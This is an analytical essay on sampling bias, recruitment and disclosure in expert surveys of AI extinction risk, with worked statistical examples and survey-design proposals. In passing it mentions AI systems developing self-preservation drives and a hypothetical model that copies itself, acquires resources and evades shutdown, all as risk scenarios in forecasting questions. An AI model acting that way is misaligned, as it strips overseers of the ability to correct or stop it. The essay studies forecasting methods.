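*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a recent paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. According to MIT Sloan, its 272 experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. These risks included people using AI to design biological weapons, and advanced systems causing mass harm through misuse or goals that conflict with people's own.

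These experts shared many of the worries that AI authors named in the UCL survey. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that false information, overreliance on AI, and fraud could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe. The two sets of results differ strikingly in how prominent catastrophe is.

Part of that difference may come from comparing risks against safety standards, which allow only a tiny chance of a very large disaster. If the limit for some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a 5 percent estimate is 500 times the limit, even if the person who gave it expects deepfakes to cause more trouble in practice. ESPAI's typical respondent would therefore also have put extinction far above the limit, despite ranking false information first on a list of concerns.

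Recruitment could change which AI risk comes out on top. Suppose 80 percent of the AI safety specialists on a panel and 10 percent of everyone else rank catastrophe first. If a third of the panel are specialists, 33 percent of all members rank catastrophe first. If two thirds are specialists, 57 percent do. The organisers can therefore turn a minority view into a majority one by choosing whom to invite.

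The Delphi study collected answers anonymously over three rounds and published them only in aggregate. This should make it harder for experts to promote their own interests or defer to famous colleagues. These methods can't correct for the choice of panel, and readers can't tell from the total of 272 participants how many people declined.

An expert's profession can shape both the questions they are asked and the answers they give. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the views of 111 national security experts on AI in military operations, cybersecurity, intelligence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concerns included catastrophic risks, the use of AI in nuclear systems, and governments' lack of preparation. The institute ran the project with support from its partner, the Future of Life Institute,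 which published a widely signed open letter on AI safety in 2023.

AI researchers rarely raise worries about international conflict without a prompt. In the UCL survey, only 0.2 percent of the open answers, from about seven people, were about international competition and conflict. Security specialists presumably think about war more than machine learning researchers do, but their questionnaire was also about national security, which may have prompted their answers. Asking those 111 specialists UCL's open question would show how many of them name nuclear weapons without a prompt.

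## Is a sample of people who study AI risk biased or better informed?

People who have thought hard about AI risk tend to give higher estimates of it. In ESPAI 2023, the median estimate of extinction risk was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Worry may lead people into the field, in which case a sample full of specialists overstates how dangerous AI looks to a well-informed person. Or studying the arguments may make people worried, in which case a sample with few specialists understates it.

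### One survey result, two histories

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 have studied AI risk closely. Of those 100, 70 are worried about it, compared with 270 (30%) of the other 900. The difference could arise because people who were already worried chose to study AI risk, or because studying it gave people good reasons to worry.

| | Worry leads to study | Study leads to worry |
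|---|---|---|
| Worried at the start | 340 | 300 |
| Who studied the risk | 70 of the 340 worried, 30 of the 660 others | 30 of the 300 worried, 70 of the 700 others |
| Minds changed by studying | None | 40 of the 70 who weren't worried |
| Worried in the survey | 70 of 100 specialists, 270 of 900 others | 70 of 100 specialists, 270 of 900 others |
| Worried if all 1,000 had studied | 340 | 700 |

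Most readers probably want to know the figure in the last row. A single survey can't show whether it is 340 or 700, because it records what people think and know on one day, but not whether the opinion or the knowledge came first.

The sample is probably both biased and better informed to some degree. A taste for abstract arguments could also make someone more likely both to read about AI risk and to believe in it. Selection can also lower a group's estimates. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may give up forecasting to work on the problem, which lowers the average estimate among the remaining superforecasters.

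### What do AI researchers know about the arguments?

Severin Field surveyed 111 people about their beliefs and their familiarity with AI safety concepts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. Most of those he emailed were NeurIPS authors. He added about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme. Field was an ERA fellow, and the programme funded the study.

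| Concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
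| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and another 16 percent knew a little about it. Some of the remaining 63 percent had also heard the term, so the claim in the paper's abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it is too strong.

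People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51 percent) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The gaps in respondents' knowledge also extended beyond safety. When Field asked about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, 41 percent had never heard of them or had heard of them but knew no more.

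In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the arguments, and Field suggests something similar. But the same correlation would appear if some people hadn't read about the risk because they already thought it was overstated.

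A handful of recruits might even account for most of the correlation. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably just seven of them. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, about 1.7 points below everyone else. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and the others 1.1, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. The contrast between the seven and the rest (8 and 92 percent of the sample) would then produce a correlation of

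0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.19

even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship, so Field's choice of recruitment channel may have created much of the pattern. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much.

### Do the arguments change people's minds?

An experiment can separate learning from selection, because the organisers decide who reads what. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. After the reading, answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change could easily have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

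A bigger and more casual test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, polled about 570 members of the American public. Each person estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments and estimated the risk again. In the main round, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it.

In the first round, the organisers had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. If that holds for researchers too, the effect of studying AI risk depends on what they read. A specialist who has read mostly one side could be both better informed than other researchers and more biased.

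The audience at the Harvard talk changed their estimates more. Kestin and Soares found that 9 of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But there was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the poll was anonymous.

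Before the talk, people who knew a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little. This is only weak evidence against the idea that learning about AI risk produces worry, because the audience had chosen to attend. People who knew little about AI risk but still came to a talk about extinction were probably worried already. This selection can hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the wider population.

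Months of argument seem, if anything, to lower the estimates of people who already know the subject. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the XPT's AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent over the tournament. He suggests either persuasion or the news at the time could explain the fall, and the many experts who dropped out may have contributed too. The concerned group's median also fell in the later debate between sceptics and concerned participants.

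These studies lasted between a few minutes and a few months, whereas specialists have often read about AI risk for years. Researchers could measure the effect of those years by interviewing a group of students annually from the start of their doctorates and recording their risk estimates, reading and jobs. If estimates rose mainly before people moved into safety work, that would suggest selection, while a rise afterwards would suggest learning or the influence of new colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed its LEAP panel nine times by June 2026 and could add such questions.

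Researchers could also pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend a week studying the best arguments from both sides. Career histories would help if they included people who studied AI risk, found the case weak and left, because samples of specialists miss them.

### How many independent opinions does a close community have?

Even specialists who were persuaded by arguments may have heard them from the same few people. Many work for organisations with the same funders, read the same forums and go to the same events. About 42 percent of the XPT's experts had attended an EA meetup. Some said they had based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book, and Karger remembers a superforecaster replying that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs". If ten experts take their forecasts from one book, their ten answers contain little more information than the book.

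Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent opinions that would give an equally precise average. For *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, it is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For the XPT's 32 AI experts, a correlation of 0.1 gives 32 ÷ 4.1, or about 8.

| Correlation between experts' errors | 32 experts | 300 experts | Upper limit |
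|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 300 | None |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the errors of experts in the same community have a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 32 is equivalent to about 3.1 independent experts. Recruiting 268 more people from that community adds almost nothing. Replacing half of the 32 with people from a different community would raise the effective number from 3.1 to 5.8, if the two communities' errors were unrelated.

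Ordinary confidence intervals assume that forecasts are independent. Karger gives this as a reason to distrust the apparent statistical significance of the fall from 6 to 3 percent.

Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI risk are correlated, and their answers alone can't show it. A mistake that everyone makes shifts all the estimates without bringing them closer together. Agreement doesn't prove that experts share a mistake, since people can also agree because they have good evidence, as astronomers do about the date of the next eclipse.

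The same discount applies to other groups. Superforecasters have their own forum and habits of thought, such as expecting the world to change slowly. Machine learning researchers have similar training, and many work for companies that profit from AI. Critics sometimes add that safety researchers' jobs depend on the danger seeming real. That is a fair reason for caution, though people motivated by money could earn more by building AI.

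Specialists can also reply that choosing to study a danger doesn't normally disqualify anyone from assessing it. It would be absurd, for example, to exclude seismologists from a panel on earthquake risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that experts in building AI are often the wrong people to ask about its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Field's figures partly support this. But Yampolskiy also defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and whether a consensus exists is one of the questions these surveys are meant to answer.

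The comparison with seismology has a weakness too. People seldom become AI safety researchers unless they already think the danger is serious, whereas people become seismologists whether or not they expect a disastrous earthquake soon. Seismologists can also regularly test their ideas against real earthquakes, but if a forecast that humanity will survive turns out to be wrong, no one will be left to learn from it. Forecasts of AI progress can at least be tested without relying on anyone's opinion.

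### Who has predicted AI progress best?

The two groups in the XPT forecast when AI would reach certain scores on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the groups assigned these probabilities to the actual outcomes.

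| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

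If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four surprises, so the outcomes may be correlated, just as forecasters' opinions can be. If the surprises amount to a single piece of evidence, the typical ratio on one question, about 2.8 to 1, is a better guide.

The experts' advantage on AI may also come from a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own field, which hurt them on climate technology. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

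Other contests on AI progress gave similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts of benchmark scores that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores the most. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

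The pattern has continued since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

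Published AI researchers probably made a very large error too. In the ESPAI survey in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd links to a document on AI Impacts' website that contains at least some of the survey's results.

*AI 2027*, a scenario written by people who take extinction seriously, was one of the most accurate forecasts, although many readers considered it extreme. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. He isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, and had argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. But he lists his own errors, including giving a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a type of mathematics problem by the end of 2027. A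 bigger limitation is that AI progress sped up during the period he scored, which favours anyone who habitually expects fast progress.

These records weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on AI questions. They are weaker evidence on whether safety specialists are biased, because they mostly compare superforecasters with AI experts in general. A direct test would compare the accuracy of safety specialists and other AI researchers on the same questions.

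### Why does accuracy on AI progress say little about extinction?

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on near-term events and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Karger also compared the most and least worried thirds of participants and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Because the two groups predicted nearly the same things for 2025, we can't use what happened that year to tell which group is right about 2100.

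Capable AI would cause extinction only if people gave it power or failed to keep it from taking power, their safeguards failed, and they could not recover. Benchmark scores test only forecasts of capability. The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what AI would do to the world than about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, but the experts gave a 25 percent chance to a year of economic growth above 15 percent before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent.

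Forecasters who are wrong about AI's capabilities can still be right about its effects. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large impact on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later debate show how little a better forecast of capability might change. They gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and a 0.12 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then. If such a catastrophe requires AI that capable, they put its probability, given that the AI exists, at

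0.12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.13 percent

If they became certain that this AI would arrive, their estimate would therefore rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. An earlier arrival could raise it more, because it would leave more of the century for something to go wrong.

Participants in that debate also searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers might bring the two sides closer together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics would still have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, if an independent evaluator had found that a leading AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down.

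## How could experts be sampled and reported better?

Much of the doubt about ESPAI concerns the 85 percent of researchers who didn't reply. Organisers could address this by spending the same money on getting answers from a larger share of a smaller group, since emailing more people won't remove the doubt.

### Fewer invitations, more persistence

The forum commenter lilly suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying them about $100 each. Organisers could invite only 500, who would still represent the full list, apart from chance differences, if chosen at random. With so few people to reach, staff could track down new addresses, write personal letters, telephone and offer a much larger fee.

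A survey with a budget of $140,000 could pay 2,800 people $50 each, or pay 300 people $300 each and have $50,000 left for staff time. Suppose that under either design, 57.8 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

| | Email everyone | Pursue a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,500 | 500 |
| Replies | 2,800 (15%) | 300 (60%) |
| Margin of error from chance | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |
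| Worst-case range for the whole list | 9% to 94% | 35% to 75% |

The worst-case ranges allow for any answers the nonrespondents might have given. Sampling only 500 people adds about four points of uncertainty at each end.

The small survey has more sampling error, but nonresponse can bias its result much less. If persistence in seeking replies removed all of that bias, the small survey would usually be closer to the truth than the large one if selection shifted the large survey's result by at least about 2.7 percentage points. That shift would occur if researchers who answer 5 percent or more were only about 1.12 times as likely to reply as the rest.

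Neither survey could prove that the median is at least 5 percent, because in both, the share of invited researchers who gave at least 5 percent could be below half. Ruling that out would take a response rate of about 87 percent. But the small survey would give a higher minimum for the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance. If 38 percent of its respondents did, they would make up at least 23 percent of everyone invited, give or take about four points. The large survey's minimum is only 6 percent.

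The main drawback of a smaller survey is that it gives less detail. ESPAI asked about 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, and each respondent forecast four of them, so Grace and colleagues had around 250 forecasts per task. With 300 respondents, they would have had about 31. Organisers could keep the large survey for AI milestones and use a small, persistent one for a few questions about risk.

A 60 percent response rate may also be too much to expect from AI researchers. Reminders help. AI Impacts reports that ESPAI's 2022 response rate roughly doubled after several reminders. Keeping the survey open longer might help too. In 2023 most people received their invitation on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October, so anyone away for those nine days missed it. Keeping it open for two months would have taken little extra effort.

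### Following up the people who didn't reply

Organisers who have already emailed everyone can still learn about the nonrespondents. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau proposed mailing questionnaires to a large sample and then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who hadn't replied, a method statisticians call two-phase sampling.

Suppose 15 percent of a list of 18,500 reply, and 58 percent of them answer 5 percent or more. The organisers then pick 300 of the 15,700 nonrespondents at random and persuade all of them to answer. If 40 percent of the 300 answer 5 percent or more, the estimate for the whole list is

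0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.40 ≈ 0.43

The margin of error is about five points, so the median for the list would be below 5 percent, although the first round put it at 5 percent or above. Each person in the follow-up represents about 52 nonrespondents, so the 300 follow-up answers can outweigh the 2,800 from the first round.

Some of the 300 would refuse again. If only 180 answered, and 40 percent of those gave an estimate of 5 percent or more, the worst-case range for the whole list would be 29 to 63 percent. That would leave open whether the median is above or below 5 percent, but it is far narrower than 9 to 94 percent. Müller and Bostrom tried a follow-up of this kind and got three replies from 28 people, so the second round needs more than another email.

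Paying $300 each for 300 replies would add $90,000 to the cost of the first survey. Organisers could save time and probably get more replies by asking only the most important question. They would also have to justify paying reluctant people six times as much as those who answered promptly, some of whom might wait for a higher offer next time. ESPAI's organisers avoided a similar unfairness in 2023 by extending the $50 payment to the pilot group, whom they had first asked to take part unpaid.

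### Clues that cost almost nothing

People who answer only after the third reminder would have been nonrespondents if the organisers had stopped at two, so comparing them with people who answered straight away gives a hint about those who never replied. If 62 percent of early repliers and 54 percent of late ones put the risk at 5 percent or more, organisers should suspect that the share among nonrespondents is lower still.

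Comparing early and late replies requires no extra data collection if the survey software records the time of each reply. But the comparison works best as a guide to nonrespondents who were slow or busy. Someone who refused because they think the subject is foolish may have little in common with someone who forgot. Grace and colleagues don't appear to report this comparison for ESPAI, where the reminders went out over only a week.

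Organisers can weight responses using traits they know for everyone on the list, or for a random sample of it. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the list divided by its share of the respondents. In ESPAI, women were roughly 9.5 percent of the list and 6.6 percent of the respondents, so each woman's answers would count 1.44 times and each man's 0.97 times.

Large weights make results less precise. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of a list but only 15 of 300 respondents. Each of the 15 gets a weight of 4, and together they determine a fifth of the result. The weighted sample is then about as precise as 200 unweighted respondents.

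Weighting by career traits can't correct for opinions that those traits don't predict, so organisers should also look for public evidence of people's views. For example, two widely signed letters about AI safety appeared in 2023, before ESPAI's invitations went out. If 2 percent of the people invited had signed one and 4 percent of the respondents had, signatories would have been about twice as likely to reply as others. Organisers could then correct for this by giving signatories' answers less weight. Outsiders could attempt a rough version of this check, because the ESPAI paper thanks many participants by name, with their permission. The signatures could reveal an excess of worried researchers, but to detect a shortage of sceptics, organisers would also need public statements by people who dismiss the risk.

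### Several lists, several results

None of these methods accounts for people who were never on the list. Organisers can reduce this coverage error by sampling from several lists, such as those of conference authors, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP already recruits in roughly this way.

Reporting results separately for each list of experts is more useful than reporting one combined figure. A combined median requires deciding how much each profession's opinion should count, and no fact about the professions determines that. With separate medians, readers who trust engineers more than policy specialists can look at the engineers' answers.

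Organisers who do want a combined figure have to allow for people on more than one list. Suppose they invite one author in ten and half of all company staff. A company researcher with a recent conference paper has two chances of selection, for a total probability of

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The researcher's weight should therefore be 1/0.55, or about 1.8, compared with 10 for an author who is on only the first list. Without this correction, company researchers who publish would count far too much.

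This requires more work on lists that are hard to build and may yield few replies. Only 3.5 percent of the industry staff on LEAP's lists took part.

### Choosing a panel more fairly

Tournaments can't rely on random samples alone, because few people will spend 50 hours on a project run by strangers. Organisers can at least prevent any one recruitment channel from supplying most of the participants.

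Organisers could set quotas by community. The XPT's organisers balanced their experts by topic, but they could also have divided the 32 places for AI experts in advance, with eight each for company researchers, machine learning academics, safety specialists and policy researchers. With quotas, one network couldn't have decided the median by responding in large numbers. The eight people in each group might still not be typical of it, and the choice of quotas would also affect the result. Organisers may also have to leave places empty or accept weaker candidates.

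Organisers could also let people who disagree about AI risk nominate the panel. If organisers who worry about AI choose the sceptics themselves, they may pick sceptics whose arguments they find easy to answer. Letting prominent sceptics and worried researchers each choose their own representatives avoids this. But each side will probably nominate people with firm views, which leaves out people with moderate ones. Organisers could instead ask both sides to mark which candidates they consider competent, and draw the panel at random from those both sides accept.

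However they recruit experts, organisers can ask everyone they invite for a quick forecast, including those who decline to join. The XPT's organisers came close to this in their public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which offered ten $2,000 prizes to people who completed the sign-up form, with better odds for those whose forecasts were more accurate. Offering a similar prize to people who don't want a place would show whether those who join are more worried than those who decline.

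Organisers should also publish medians with and without participants who have ties to a single network, along with the number of people in each group. This doesn't correct a skewed sample, but it takes almost no work and shows how much the result depends on who took part. The XPT's organisers could still do this for participants who had attended EA meetups.

### What a study should disclose

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires researchers to make only those claims about a wider population that their sampling frame and methods justify. By that rule, ESPAI supports claims about authors at six venues more directly than claims about "AI experts".

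Most of the items below come from AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*. AAPOR doesn't require researchers to report participants' ties to a movement, but those ties matter for studies of AI risk.

| Item | ESPAI 2023 | XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Yes, authors at six venues | Partly, channels described in general terms |
| Invitations by channel | Yes, one channel with 18,459 working addresses | No |
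| Replies | Yes, 2,778 | Yes, about 500 applicants and 80 experts chosen |
| Exclusions | Yes, with rules for removing inconsistent answers | Partly, screening described but not the people turned down |
| Pay | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor | Yes | Not named in the public call |
| Participants' affiliations | Partly, academia or industry | Partly, meetup attendance but no forecasts split by it |

AAPOR revised its rules in June 2026, after both studies, but its 2021 checklist already covered recruitment, sponsors and weighting. ESPAI does well on most items. Its organisers also published the full questionnaire, a sample invitation and anonymised answers. They don't appear to say whether they weighted the results, which AAPOR wants researchers to state even if they used no weights.

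ESPAI's vague invitation is compatible with the AAPOR code, which forbids misleading claims about a study's purpose but lets researchers withhold details that could bias the answers, provided they tell anyone who asks that they can't reveal everything.

The XPT's biggest omission is the number of invitations sent. AAPOR's stricter rule for volunteer samples like this one is that researchers should give a margin of error only if they explain the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. An interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts' median therefore needs that explanation beside it.

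Disclosure helps only if readers can find it. AAPOR asks researchers to make the details accessible without making readers search several documents. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results could find only one paragraph describing the experts in the 754-page report. Another pointed out that an appendix includes a warning that the experts can't be considered representative, but no discussion of how they might differ from their colleagues. That reader expected most people to forget the warning. Grace acknowledges a similar problem with ESPAI. She calls its 2022 write-up "terse" and partly blames it for later misunderstandings.

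### Privacy, borders and busy people

More disclosure can expose participants. In its code, AAPOR now tells researchers to consider whether someone could use AI to work out who gave which answers. The XPT had only 12 biological experts, so splitting their forecasts by career stage and meetup attendance could leave one recognisable person in a group. Publishing results only for groups of at least ten would reduce this danger. For the XPT, that would mean pooling experts across topics before splitting them.

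Paying participants abroad is difficult. Grace describes sending $50 to 2,000 people in many countries and banking systems as "miserable". ESPAI's payment service refused to pay some participants, and in some countries the organisers could offer only a donation to charity. If a donation attracts fewer people than cash, researchers in those countries will be underrepresented, and paying more elsewhere would make this worse.

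Larger fees may not persuade more experts to take part. ESPAI's $100 offer in 2022 had no obvious benefit, and even $300 may not matter to a senior researcher at an AI company, who might respond better to a two-minute questionnaire or a call from a colleague. Higher fees also give people more reason to let an AI system fill in the survey, so organisers would need to check for that.

Organisers could test the fee in a pilot before committing the whole budget to it. Suppose they chose 200 researchers at random and offered half of them $50 each for responding and the other half $400 each. If the larger fee doubled the response rate from 15 to 30 percent, the pilot would have about a three in four chance of detecting the difference, and the fees would total about $12,750. The pilot would be too small to show whether the extra respondents held different views, so organisers would still need the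 larger follow-up to measure the bias.
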